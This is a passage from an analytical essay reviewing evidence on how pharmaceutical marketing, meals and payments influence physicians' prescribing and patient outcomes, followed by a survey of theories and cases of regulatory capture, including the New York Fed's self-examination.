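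Representatives also used what they saw in the office, such as a family photograph or a tennis racquet, to start conversations. Afterwards they typed the names, birthdays and hobbies that came up into a database. Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe a different approach for each kind of physician.

| Physician | Representative's approach |
|---|---|
| Friendly | Becomes a friend, then asks for prescriptions as a favour |
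| Sees the relationship as a trade | Keeps it businesslike |
| Sceptical, prefers evidence to charm | Is respectful, brings journal articles and asks the physician to teach |
| Refuses to see representatives | Feeds and flatters the staff, who may pass on the message |

Sales representatives show sceptical physicians, who take pride in following the evidence, evidence that the company has chosen. Being hard to charm does not protect these physicians from selective evidence, and those who have seen through the charm may be less alert to the selection.

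This critical account, by a former insider and a critic of the industry, is almost twenty years old. Another former representative, Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, described much the same practices at a discussion reported in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005). She said representatives knew "to the dime" what doctors prescribed and learned to pitch to particular personality types. She had no scientific training, and was alarmed when doctors brought over patients' charts and asked for advice. Neither account measures how much tailoring adds to sales, and a standard talk might work nearly as well. But companies evidently thought tailoring was worth paying for. Grennan and colleagues found that companies seek out responsive physicians, which suggests that the companies' information was good enough to identify them.

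### Influence through colleagues

A representative can visit a limited number of physicians, but physicians also learn from one another. Agha and Zeltzer measured this peer influence for three new anticoagulants, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, between 2014 and 2016. For each drug, about a third of physicians received meals, but fewer than 2% received fees for services such as speaking and consulting. The median fee was above $2,000, and these few physicians received two thirds of the money.

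After a company paid a physician such a fee, the physician prescribed more of the drug, and so did their peers, defined as physicians who shared at least 11 Medicare patients with them in a year. In the 2019 working paper, Agha and Zeltzer estimated the increase at about 2% for each peer. That was a twentieth of the effect on the paid physician, but paid physicians had more than 60 peers on average, so the combined effect on peers was roughly three times as large. Meals changed the prescribing of the physicians who ate them but had no detectable effect on their peers' prescribing.

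The peers' prescribing helps distinguish between possible explanations. The company had not chosen them for their enthusiasm about the drug, so targeting is less likely to explain why they prescribed more of it. Gratitude for the fee cannot explain the increase, because they had not received it. They may have heard the paid physician speak or noticed what their shared patients were taking. Their use of the drug also rose among patients who had not been taking any anticoagulant, so they were not only renewing a colleague's prescriptions.

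Over the three years, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of these drugs by 23%, and peer influence accounted for a quarter of the increase. The published version (2022) found that payments increased prescriptions both for patients who should have the drugs and for patients with a condition that makes the drugs inadvisable. The working paper had also found no sign that payments brought prescribing closer to clinical guidelines, so physicians don't seem to have learned from the companies or from each other which patients to treat.

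A speaker can help sell a product without saying anything false or even mentioning it. One of the general practitioners gave the example of a consultant who talks to GPs about the importance of vitamin D at a meeting sponsored by a company that sells a vitamin D supplement. The consultant may believe everything in the talk. Fugh-Berman and Ahari write that representatives "recruit and audition" respected physicians as speakers. A company with many honest experts to choose from only has to pick those who already agree with it.

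### Other people's weakness

Physicians tend to think that marketing influences other physicians more than themselves. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed 117 first- and second-year residents (physicians in training) at a university hospital programme, of whom 105 replied. Of those who replied, 61% said that promotions and contacts with industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other physicians were equally unaffected. They judged whether a gift was appropriate more by its cost than by its educational value. All 13 who considered conference lunches inappropriate had nonetheless accepted them.

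Any one of these residents could have been right, and the survey did not check their prescribing. *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) compared beliefs with behaviour. A drug company had invited physicians on all-expenses-paid trips to resorts in the southern US, where they attended symposia about its products. The researchers interviewed ten invited physicians for each of two symposia and tracked the hospital pharmacy's use of two drugs for 22 months before the trips and 17 months after. Most of those who went believed the trip would not alter their prescribing. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Both increases differed significantly from the national pattern at large hospitals.

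The records covered the pharmacy's total stock, so they don't show which physicians changed their prescribing. The symposium's content may also have persuaded people. Even if it did, physicians who expected no change would have underestimated how company hospitality and science could affect prescribing.

More recent surveys show less certainty. Gameiro, Gameiro and colleagues (2024), in *Physician's perceptions regarding the pharmaceutical industry*, asked new physicians in Brazil in 2014 and 2015 whether representatives' visits influence prescribing; 43% agreed and 44% disagreed. Summing up the research, Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski (2026), in *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust*, write that only a minority of physicians accept that gifts or visits influence them, and that physicians more readily believe their colleagues are influenced. The neurotechnology physicians were divided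 too. One mocked the attitude "I'm smart, so I'm unbiased." Another admitted to some implicit bias between devices but relied on "company agnostic" personal decision rules. A third said a company's recommendations did influence treatment, but had never felt that those recommendations departed from standard care.

The Munich students judged themselves much more accurately. At the end, they estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64.0% of the time, close to the true figure of 63.9%. They underestimated the other decision makers, guessing 57.9%. A student can roughly count the bad choices among 20, many of which had an obvious right answer, but a physician whose lunches add one defensible prescription a month has no clear errors to count. The students' accuracy did not protect their clients, though, so it is doubtful that telling physicians about their bias would be enough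 to remove it.

### Why sincerity is weak evidence

Most physicians who say that they prescribe only what is best for the patient probably mean it. They could still be wrong, as the psychologist Jason Dana explains in a paper for the US National Academies, because people who stand to gain from a conclusion tend to unconsciously give more weight to the evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. Dana had made the case earlier with the economist George Loewenstein, in a 2003 article on gifts to physicians.

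A physician who earns speaking fees from the maker of drug A might read two trials, one that favours A and one that favours drug B. The physician accepts the first because it looks sound, but finds the second unwelcome, reads its methods section and rightly criticises it because many patients dropped out. The first trial may have the same flaw, but the physician has no reason to look for it. Each step is honest, and the physician ends up sincerely believing that the evidence favours A.

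This differs from what happened in Munich, where decision makers knew which product was better and chose the other one. A physician moved by reciprocity might feel slightly guilty, but one with self-serving bias sees no reason to. Self-serving bias also requires that the physician have something to gain. The gain is clear with speaking fees or research funding, but less clear with a sandwich the physician has already eaten. Still, a physician who enjoys the lunches has a reason to conclude that they are harmless. For small gifts, warmth toward the giver seems to explain the prescribing better than self-serving bias does, though the bias seems to better explain why physicians deny being influenced.

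A physician's sincere claim to be unaffected by marketing is strong evidence of independence only if uninfluenced physicians make that claim much more often than influenced ones. Suppose 65% of uninfluenced physicians and 60% of influenced physicians make it. If a patient initially thinks there is a 50% chance that their physician is uninfluenced, hearing the claim should raise that to only 52%. The patient would learn more from the physician's prescribing records.

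### Payments from rival companies

Some physicians defend accepting meals from drug companies by saying that they accept them from all the competing companies, so the influences should cancel out. The Munich experiment can't test this defence. Malmendier and Schmidt let only one producer give a gift in each round because two gifts might have neutralised each other.

In *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, Keetley, Zakaria and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 2,460 US oncologists from 2017 to 2019, looking at three classes of cancer drug with three competing brands each. The share of oncologists who had received payments connected with all three brands was 1.6% for a class of lung cancer drugs, about a quarter for leukaemia drugs and 34.3% for a class of breast cancer drugs. Most of these payments were meals. Without food and drink, the share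 for the breast cancer drugs drops to 1.3%. So most oncologists could not use this defence even if it were sound.

Physicians with several sponsors still prescribed differently from unpaid colleagues. Among leukaemia specialists paid in connection with all three brands, dasatinib made up 43.0% of prescriptions in its class, compared with 52.9% among unpaid physicians. In the breast cancer class, palbociclib's share was 93.5% instead of 97.3%, while ribociclib's was 3.3% instead of 0.1%. Only four physicians had payments for all three lung cancer drugs, but among those with payments for two, osimertinib's share was 61.0% instead of 75.9%. In each class, the drug that unpaid physicians used most had a smaller share among physicians with several sponsors. If competing payments do spread prescriptions more evenly across brands, patients would be worse off wherever the leading drug was prescribed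 most because it was better.

Keetley and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between the physicians. Companies may have sought out oncologists who already liked to vary their prescriptions, and those with payments for all three brands were more likely to be heavy prescribers. Physicians paid by every company may also receive far more from one than from another. In the lung cancer group, fees and meals connected with osimertinib averaged $5,398 per physician, compared with $1 for gefitinib. Keetley and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from the committees of outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration. Members with ties to a single company appeared biased, and ties to several competitors seemed to reduce the bias.

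Competing payments could at best cancel out each paying company's advantage over the others. In the anticoagulant study, prescriptions grew for the whole class of new drugs, so the extra prescriptions did not come at the expense of competing brands. Keetley and colleagues report that payments have moved physicians treating leukaemia away from imatinib, an older and less toxic drug, toward dasatinib and nilotinib. Companies stop making promotional payments for a drug once it has generic competitors, as imatinib does. An oncologist who accepts every invitation will therefore hear companies promote each of the three newer drugs but not imatinib.

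## When influence informs and when it distorts

Lunches and sales talks can sway physicians who think they are immune, but patients wouldn't necessarily be better off if these meetings stopped. The US regulator approved nearly 500 cancer drugs, or new uses for them, in about a decade, according to Carey and colleagues. Treatment plans are complicated, and new trials keep changing the advice on how to use the drugs. A representative who works on one product all day may know its side effects and interactions better than an oncologist who prescribes it twice a month, and can answer a question over lunch that would otherwise take the oncologist an evening of reading.

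Even a poorly informed, self-interested representative could do patients good by promoting a drug that physicians habitually underprescribe. Physicians underuse some good treatments, including beta blockers for heart disease, drugs that lower blood sugar in diabetes, and statins. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that US statin use would have risen by 24% if physicians had fully followed the 2013 cardiology guidelines.

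This defence is a claim about patients, so prescribing figures alone can't test it. Two of the best studies of drug company payments also examined patient outcomes, and their findings differed.

### More spending on cancer drugs, but no gain in survival

The cancer study described earlier covered 99 drugs that physicians inject or infuse. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4%, or about $41 a month per physician from an average of $1,002, and returned to its old level within a year. After a physician's first payment from any company, spending on all cancer drugs rose by 8.9% and the number of patients receiving them rose by 6.3%.

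Carey and colleagues then calculated what share of each physician's cancer-drug patients died within a year. If the representatives had steered physicians toward better drugs, this share should have fallen after a payment. It did not fall detectably, and the data rule out a drop of more than 0.74 percentage points, or about 4% of the average death rate. If anything, deaths within two years were slightly higher.

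The patients had also changed. Carey and colleagues used each patient's type of cancer, other illnesses, hospital stays and demographics to predict their risk of dying. By the third quarter after a payment, the average predicted risk was about 5% lower, because physicians had begun giving cancer drugs to healthier people. That should have reduced the death rate even if the drugs did nothing. After adjusting for this change, the researchers estimated a small rise in deaths, which could easily be due to chance, and the largest fall consistent with the data shrank to 0.2 points.

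Carey told the public radio station WUSF (2024) that payments did not seem to lead physicians to prescribe drugs that kept patients alive longer than the ones they would otherwise have received. This is the right comparison for judging the defence, because an excellent drug may be no better than the one it replaces.

The result is somewhat less decisive than it looks. Carey and colleagues calculated that deaths should fall by 2.05 percentage points if payments brought patients the benefits of new immunotherapies, which were the subject of two thirds of the payments. That is far more than the data allow. But they in effect assumed that a payment changes the treatment of all the physician's patients. The rises in spending and patient numbers suggest that it changes treatment for far fewer, perhaps one in ten. In that case the same benefit would reduce the overall death rate by only about 0.2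 points. A fall of that size is well within the range consistent with the unadjusted results, and right at the edge of the range consistent with the adjusted ones. So the study gives good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't exclude a modest one for the few patients whose treatment changed.

The study could also have missed some benefits. A drug might spare patients side effects without extending their lives, or extend their lives only after the two years that Carey and colleagues followed. They suggest that the extra prescribing might have achieved little because physicians used the drugs on slow-growing cancers, on cancers that surgery and radiation usually treat successfully, or for purposes for which no trial had shown a benefit.

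Even a modest benefit might not justify the cost. In the study's sample, which covers a fifth of patients in traditional Medicare, each paid physician's extra prescribing cost about $11,000 a year. If deaths fell by the most that the unadjusted data allow, each additional year of healthy life would cost about $37,000, which many health systems would accept. With the largest fall allowed after adjustment, it would cost $140,000, above the usual US threshold of $100,000. Both figures are best cases, and the central estimates show no health gain.

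Marketing was not the only pressure on these physicians' judgement, because they already had a financial interest in which drugs they chose before the representative arrived. Medicare paid them 104.3% of a drug's average sales price, whatever they had paid for it, so they generally earned more from a more expensive drug.

### Statins and the hospital next door

Grennan and colleagues studied cardiologists' prescribing of statins to Medicare patients in 2011 and 2012. Two companies were promoting the brands Lipitor and Crestor, which cost patients about seven times as much as generic statins. About two thirds of the cardiologists received a meal from at least one of the companies. Of the physicians who had a meal from a company one year, 73% had another the next. An event study built around a first payment would miss much of the effect of such lasting relationships, so the researchers compared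 different cardiologists instead. They therefore needed another way to account for how companies chose which physicians to target.

The researchers needed an instrument, which is economists' term for something that, in this case, affected which cardiologists got meals but didn't otherwise affect what they prescribed. They used the rules of academic medical centres, which are hospitals linked to medical schools. Some centres kept out sales representatives and banned gifts, while others hardly restricted them, and the American Medical Student Association scored each centre for strictness. Companies gain less from sending representatives to a town where the biggest hospital won't let them in, so they send fewer. Independent cardiologists nearby then get fewer meals, even though the hospital's rules don't apply to them.

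Imagine two similar towns, each with 100 independent cardiologists. In the town with the lax hospital, 60 of them get lunches, and the 100 together write 3,000 prescriptions for the promoted drug. In the town with the strict hospital, 50 get lunches and the 100 write 2,900 prescriptions. If the towns differ in no other relevant way, the ten extra lunch relationships explain the 100 extra prescriptions, an average of ten each. The company's careful choice of lunch guests in both towns doesn't bias this estimate, because the calculation compares all the cardiologists in each town rather than guests with non-guests.

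The actual differences between regions were about this large. Cardiologists were about 7 percentage points less likely to get a meal where the rules of nearby centres were one standard deviation stricter. This effect weakened with distance from the centre, as expected if it came from how companies deploy their representatives.

The method would fail if strict hospitals affected their neighbours' prescribing in some other way, such as by spreading a preference for generics among local cardiologists. Grennan and colleagues used an algorithm to select controls from 129 characteristics of physicians, hospitals and markets. Their estimates held up when they varied the controls, as long as they compared similar regions. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out unmeasured differences.

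They estimate that a meal relationship raised prescribing of the promoted statin by about a third for the average cardiologist (34% in one calculation and 32% in another). The increase was 54% for the cardiologists whom companies chose and 8% for those they passed over. A simple comparison would have missed this effect, because the promoted brands had a slightly smaller market share among cardiologists who got meals from their makers (3.3%) than among those who did not (3.6%). The companies had picked cardiologists who were responsive and had many patients, but who would otherwise have prescribed less of the brand than their colleagues. Targeting therefore hid the effect of payments in this case, whereas in most of the studies described earlier it made the effect look larger than it was.

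### What the extra prescriptions were worth

To find out whether patients gained, Grennan and colleagues modeled the statin market and simulated a ban on meals. In the simulation, use of the two brands fell by 19% and use of all statins by 5%. About 42% of the brands' extra prescriptions had replaced a generic, which for most patients meant paying more for a close substitute. The rest had gone to people who would otherwise not have taken a statin.

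The value of a statin to those people can't be read off their behaviour. Economists usually infer how much a product is worth to someone from what they will pay for it, but that only works if the person choosing judges the product correctly. The model therefore includes a decision error, which is the gap between how much a drug is worth and how much the physician and patient act as if it is worth. In simplified form,

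value acted on = true value + decision error + effect of the meals

The error is negative if physicians and patients undervalue the drug, which might happen because the physician never ordered a cholesterol test, or because the patient feels fine and would rather try a diet. The meals have the opposite effect. Grennan and colleagues estimate that the meals increased the average cardiologist's prescribing by about as much as cutting the patient's price by $28 a month would.

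The table shows how this works for two imaginary drugs. The price and the effect of the meals are close to those in the study, and the other values are invented.

| Per month | Undervalued drug | Correctly valued drug |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the patient | $100 | $20 |
| Decision error | −$80 | $0 |
| Value acted on without meals | $20 | $20 |
| Value acted on with meals | $48 | $48 |
| Price the patient pays | $33 | $33 |
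| Patient's gain from the meals | $67 | −$13 |

In both cases the physician prescribes the drug only because of the meals, since $20 is less than the price and $48 is more. Perfect records of meals, prices and prescriptions would be the same for both columns, even though one patient gains $67 a month and the other loses $13.

The $67 gain in the first case disappears if the insurer's costs are counted. After rebates, the insurer pays roughly another $70 a month for a branded statin, which patients and taxpayers eventually cover through premiums and taxes. In the full model, meals benefit patients if the decision error is worse than −$46 a month, counting only what patients pay at the pharmacy, or worse than −$225 if the insurer's costs are included.

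Grennan and colleagues used clinical trials to estimate the actual error. In a large British trial, taking a statin faithfully for five years gave patients of about Medicare age an extra 0.69 years of life. Under cautious assumptions about how many patients keep taking their pills and what a year of life is worth, a statin is worth about $516 a month. Patients and physicians behaved as if it were worth far less, which implies an error of −$368. That is well beyond −$225, so in the model the meals benefited patients, even after paying for the expensive brands.

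This conclusion depends on the extra patients resembling those in the trial, who had coronary disease, other arterial disease or diabetes. Grennan and colleagues calculate that it would hold even if only 61% of their patients stood to benefit as much as those in the trial and the rest got no benefit. But they assume that those who benefit are spread randomly among the patients. If the meals mostly added people with little to gain, as the payments for cancer drugs seem to have done, the calculation would be too generous. Grennan and colleagues also never observed whether the patients of cardiologists who took meals lived longer, whereas Carey and colleagues did count deaths.

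### An earlier draft with a less favourable answer

Six years earlier, the same team had studied the same market over the same years and reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Physician-Industry Interactions*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2018) estimated that meals raised prescribing of the promoted statin by 73%. In their main calculation, a ban would have left consumers $190 million better off in 2011, and the total gain after subtracting the companies' losses would have been $163 million.

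The larger effect on prescribing explains only part of the difference. The draft's main calculation treated the effect of the meals as pure bias, so it counted none of the $452 million in extra value that physicians seemed to see in the brands after a meal. The team reasoned that by 2011 Lipitor had been on sale for 15 years and Crestor for eight, so cardiologists had little left to learn about either. If 42% of that apparent value had been real, consumers would have broken even.

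The draft also reached the opposite answer when the team valued statins by the years of life they add. On that measure, the meals were worth about $1.2 billion to patients, but the team presented this as a caveat because it assumed that the extra patients were suitable for treatment. The published version, *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025), instead relied on a calculation based on clinical trials to conclude that payments benefited consumers.

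The later version is the better guide because it allows for differences in how physicians respond and makes the decision error explicit. Both versions find that meals changed prescribing substantially. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how good the cardiologists' decisions would have been without the meals.

The draft's point about old drugs suggests that whether marketing informs physicians is a separate question from whether it helps patients. Defenders of marketing tend to assume that it helps patients by informing physicians, while critics tend to assume that persuasion harms patients. If cardiologists already knew the facts about Lipitor, the meals must have worked mainly as reminders or persuasion, but they may still have helped patients. A representative might also teach a physician several true and new facts about a drug, all favourable,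 and leave the physician prescribing it to people who would do better on something else.

### What earlier research found about prescribing quality

The drug industry says its marketing helps ensure that patients get the medicines they need and that physicians use them correctly. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) looked for evidence of this in 58 studies of representatives' visits, advertisements, sponsored meetings and other company information. Ten of the studies measured the quality of prescribing, for example by comparing it with guidelines or asking experts to grade it. All but one of the ten found either that physicians with more exposure to company information prescribed worse or that there was no detectable link.

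The review found no evidence of a net improvement and recommended that physicians avoid company information until there was such evidence. The review is now old, as its searches ended in February 2008, more than five years before Open Payments began. Most of the studies could show only associations, so physicians who prescribed badly may have been more willing to see representatives in the first place. None of the 58 studies examined patients' health outcomes.

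Two of the studies were randomised trials, and neither tested ordinary marketing. In Britain, a health authority had a company's representatives promote a cheaper stomach drug. In Canada, a university trained representatives to teach physicians the evidence on antibiotics for ear infections. Neither campaign detectably changed prescribing. When a regulator made the manufacturer of the painkiller propoxyphene warn physicians about its risks, by post and through its representatives, use of the drug declined no faster than before. These results count slightly against the view that representatives influence prescribing mainly by passing on facts. But three campaigns are a small sample, and companies may put less effort into messages that don't help sales.

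The one exception in the quality studies came from a talk on Lyme disease by an academic who was also a drug company executive. Researchers later asked 75 hospital residents, 22 of whom had attended the talk, how they would treat several cases. For a patient whose infection had affected the heart, the sponsor's drug was a suitable choice, and the odds of choosing it were about eight times as high among attendees. For a mild case, ordinary oral antibiotics were appropriate, and 21% of the residents who had missed the talk chose them, but none of the attendees did.

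With so few residents, and no random assignment to the talk, the exact figures don't mean much. But the pattern makes sense, because a talk that makes one drug more attractive will improve decisions about patients who need that drug and worsen decisions about patients who don't. Whether the talk helped patients overall depends on how many of each kind the residents went on to treat.

### A biased push in the right direction

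Suppose a cardiologist has 100 patients, 60 of whom should take a statin, but has prescribed one to only 48 of them. A representative brings lunch and accurately describes three trials that favour a branded statin. The representative knows of two less favourable trials but doesn't mention them or the generic statins. Over the next year the cardiologist starts four more patients on the branded statin, all of whom needed a statin.

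By the standard of better-informed judgement, the lunch did not distort these decisions, because it moved each of them closer to what the cardiologist would have decided with all the facts. The decisions still fell short of that, since most of the four patients would have done as well on a generic. The lunch looks better than no lunch, but wasteful compared with a reminder about statins from someone with nothing to sell, which would not have added the cost of a brand.

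It also worked only because the cardiologist had been prescribing too little. The representative would have given the same talk to a colleague who already treated all 60 of the patients who needed a statin, and the four extra prescriptions would then have gone to people with nothing to gain. If the lunches keep having the same effect, this cardiologist will have all 60 patients on a statin after three years, and any extra prescriptions in the fourth year will also go to people who don't need them.

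The four good decisions don't settle whether the representative manipulated the cardiologist either. Manipulation depends on the method of influence, such as deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in their judgement. Hiding the two unfavourable trials was misleading, however well the patients did. Another representative might have changed the same four decisions honestly, by describing all five trials and mentioning the generics. The prescription records would look identical, so an effect on decisions isn't enough to show manipulation.

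Because the four patients do well, the cardiologist may trust the representative too much. Someone who always recommends more of a drug will be right whenever physicians are using too little of it, but that record doesn't show what will happen with a drug they already use enough. Grennan and colleagues caution against applying their result to other drugs. They suggest that rules might allow meals only where physicians use a drug less than the evidence supports, though they admit that this would be hard to administer. As a counterexample, they cite the opioid painkiller OxyContin, whose maker also marketed it to physicians, with what they describe as devastating effects.

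## What regulatory capture is and how it is shown

Researchers can measure how a $20 lunch affects prescribing because thousands of physicians write millions of similar prescriptions, some after a lunch and some not. Regulators make fewer decisions, and no two are quite alike. An agency may write one rule on credit card fees in ten years, and nobody can observe the rule it would have written if its staff had had no contact with bankers. The study of regulatory capture has therefore relied more on theory and single cases, and researchers still disagree about what counts as proof.

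### Ageing agencies and purchased rules

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the public wanted supervision, and that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would see things as the railroads did.

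The political scientist Marver Bernstein quoted this letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described a life cycle of agencies. Public anger at an industry leads to the creation of a commission, which at first fights that industry. Then the public loses interest, and the commission is left with the firms, whose cooperation it needs to get anything done. Eventually it mostly protects them. The letter supports this account less well than its fame suggests because, as Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Olney was only predicting what the commission would do and had an interest in the matter.

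The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that firms often want the rules in the first place, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Bernstein, by contrast, described firms gradually wearing down rules that others imposed on them. One of Stigler's examples was occupational licensing, which can keep newcomers out of a trade and let those already in it charge more. The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their retrospective, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

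Stigler argued that firms can win against voters, who outnumber them, because a small group can act together more easily than a large, scattered one. He took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of a market. Five existing firms each gain $10 million a year, and 30 million households each pay an extra $2 a year. The households lose $60 million and the firms gain $50 million, so the rule does more harm than good. Now suppose a campaign for or against the rule costs $3 million. Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still be $7 million ahead after a year. 1.5 million households would each have to give up a full year's saving of $2 to pay for the opposing campaign. Each household would do better to let the others pay, since its own $2 won't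 decide the outcome. Most will never hear of the rule, because an hour spent reading about it is worth more than $2.

This reasoning explains why industry has an advantage, but industry does not always win. Carpenter and Moss point to regulation that has made food safer and air cleaner, and a ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Politicians also need votes, and scattered households have many of them, but households' attention tends to lapse. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how a coalition of hundreds of organisations pressed the US Congress for stricter financial rules in 2009 and 2010. The work then moved to the agencies, which had to fill in the details. The head of one agency estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions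 or corporations.

### A regulator who keeps quiet

Stigler's theory does not explain how a regulator could favour an industry without the legislature noticing. In a 1991 model, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained this by assuming that the regulator has information the legislature lacks. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a version of this idea simple enough to work through by hand.

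A firm wants permission to make a product. Permission is worth G to the firm. With probability q the product is unsafe, and then it does damage D to other people. The model assumes that

D > G > q × D

Say G is $10 million, D is $30 million and q is 20%. The legislature would block a product it knew to be unsafe, because the $30 million in damage is more than $10 million. If it didn't know whether the product was safe, it would allow it, because the expected damage is only 20% of $30 million, or $6 million.

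An expert at the agency investigates and may find evidence that the product is unsafe. The expert can hide such evidence but can't invent it. If the expert reports it, the legislature blocks the product and the firm loses its $10 million. If the expert hides it, the legislature receives the same empty report that an honest expert would send about a safe product, and permits the product. The expert's silence is worth up to $10 million to the firm and costs society a net $20 million.

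Tirole's remedy, proposed in a 1986 paper, was to reward officials for revealing information that hurts the firm. The reward has to match whatever the firm would pay for silence, so it can become very expensive. A firm that pays officials in money risks prosecution, which is one reason offering them a later job may work better for the firm.

### One word for several things

When the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the field in 2006, researchers used "capture" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it. In the broad sense, special interests affect any kind of state intervention, which includes nearly all successful lobbying, even lobbying that gives officials useful facts.

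Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly than the broad sense does. They count it as capture only when an industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest, and does so consistently or repeatedly. This excludes good advice from a firm and bad rules that a regulator came up with on its own.

The definition also covers cases where an industry weakens regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Stigler and Bernstein worried mainly about rules that shut out competitors. More recent complaints tend to be about rules that agencies relax or fail to enforce.

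Capture also comes in degrees. For example, a safety rule might bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year if the industry had no influence on it. If the industry weakens the rule so that the benefit falls to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the industry distorts the rule so much that the public loses $20 million a year, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. Stigler's followers often treated any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate. In the weak case, deregulating would cost the public $60 million a year, and if the industry had wanted less regulation all along, it would get the rest of what it wanted.

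### Money, information and culture

Material reward is the most familiar route to capture. It includes bribes, campaign contributions to legislators who then pressure an agency, and jobs for the agency's officials. An agency can also have material interests of its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision got part of its funding from fees paid by the banks it supervised. Kwak writes that the agency seemed to attract banks with the promise of lax regulation, and it allowed one of them, IndyMac, to backdate an injection of capital so that the bank looked sounder than it was. Threats can also lead to capture, for example when an official expects a lawsuit or a political attack from the industry after a strict decision.

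An official who depends on an industry for information can be misled even with nothing to gain from favouring the industry. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the major investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had, which gave them more room to borrow. An official who wanted to check the result had to understand the model, and the people who understood it best worked for the banks. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* (Laufer, 2023) describes the same difficulty with a specialised drug, where hardly anyone outside the company may know enough to advise the agency. In the Laffont and Tirole model, by contrast, the official knows the truth and conceals it.

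Too much information can have a similar effect. US agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that interest groups exploit this by overwhelming officials with complex material. Even if all the material is accurate, reviewing it takes up a small staff's limited time, which lets firms decide how that time is spent.

Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social ties. Kwak, a law professor, proposed the concept to explain why financial regulators so often agreed with banks in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public, and cultural capture is meant to explain why they found that contested view so convincing.

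Part of Kwak's answer is identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment, trainees randomly assigned to platoons in a Swiss military programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. A regulator might likewise give more credit to an argument from someone who seems to be the same kind of person. In 2010, staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive who had flown in from another of the institution's offices mistook a bank regulator's employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

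Status can sway people in a similar way. In another experiment, researchers named some people "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. At the hearing on the New York Fed described below, Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Federal Reserve supervisor who had said of a bank earning four to five billion dollars a quarter that it was "very hard to challenge" with that kind of money coming in.

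Relationships matter because people care what their acquaintances think of them. One study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues who sat behind them and could watch them work, but only when the cashiers and those colleagues often shared shifts. The writer Steve Randy Waldman described the effect after a US Treasury meeting for bloggers, writing, "I have been corrupted, a little." The only material benefit was cookies, but Waldman left with more sympathy for the officials.

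This is close to what happens at a drug company lunch, but the evidence for cultural capture is weaker. Event studies tracked doctors' actual prescriptions before and after meals. The experiments Kwak cites involve students, soldiers and cashiers, and none tested whether a regulator who likes a banker writes a more lenient rule. They make cultural capture plausible but don't show how common it is.

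An agency's culture can also help it resist industry influence. Kwak contrasts the banking agencies with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which people often cite as free of industry capture. Its staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, and its critics accuse it of being too close to environmental groups. Before 2010, no US agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators for that purpose.

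### The New York Fed examines itself

One of the best-documented cases comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, to study what had gone wrong with supervision before the financial crisis. Both men testified about Beim's report at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in November 2014, and *Regulatory Capture* (2015) is the transcript.

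Beim worked through the summer with eight senior vice presidents of the New York Fed, and told the senators that the report was largely in the words of those vice presidents and the witnesses they had called. The report focused on the Fed's culture and urged it to hire examiners who would ask awkward questions and challenge prevailing views, even if some proved disruptive. The Fed's general counsel later spoke of the "group think" the report had identified.

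Three years later, an examiner named Carmen Segarra secretly recorded colleagues who were supervising the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra thought Goldman had no real policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors disagreed. In another recorded dispute, a senior supervisor called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the Fed let it go ahead.

Dudley denied that either episode showed capture. He said senior supervisors, including some from outside New York, had concluded that Goldman did have a policy and wanted Segarra to find out whether it was a good one. Fed lawyers had judged the Santander deal legal, the deal was public, and the Bank of Spain had no objection. Dudley also said that the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations. Beim had not been back to check, but he thought the recordings suggested less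 change than he had hoped. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back for a new public review, and Dudley promised only to think about it.

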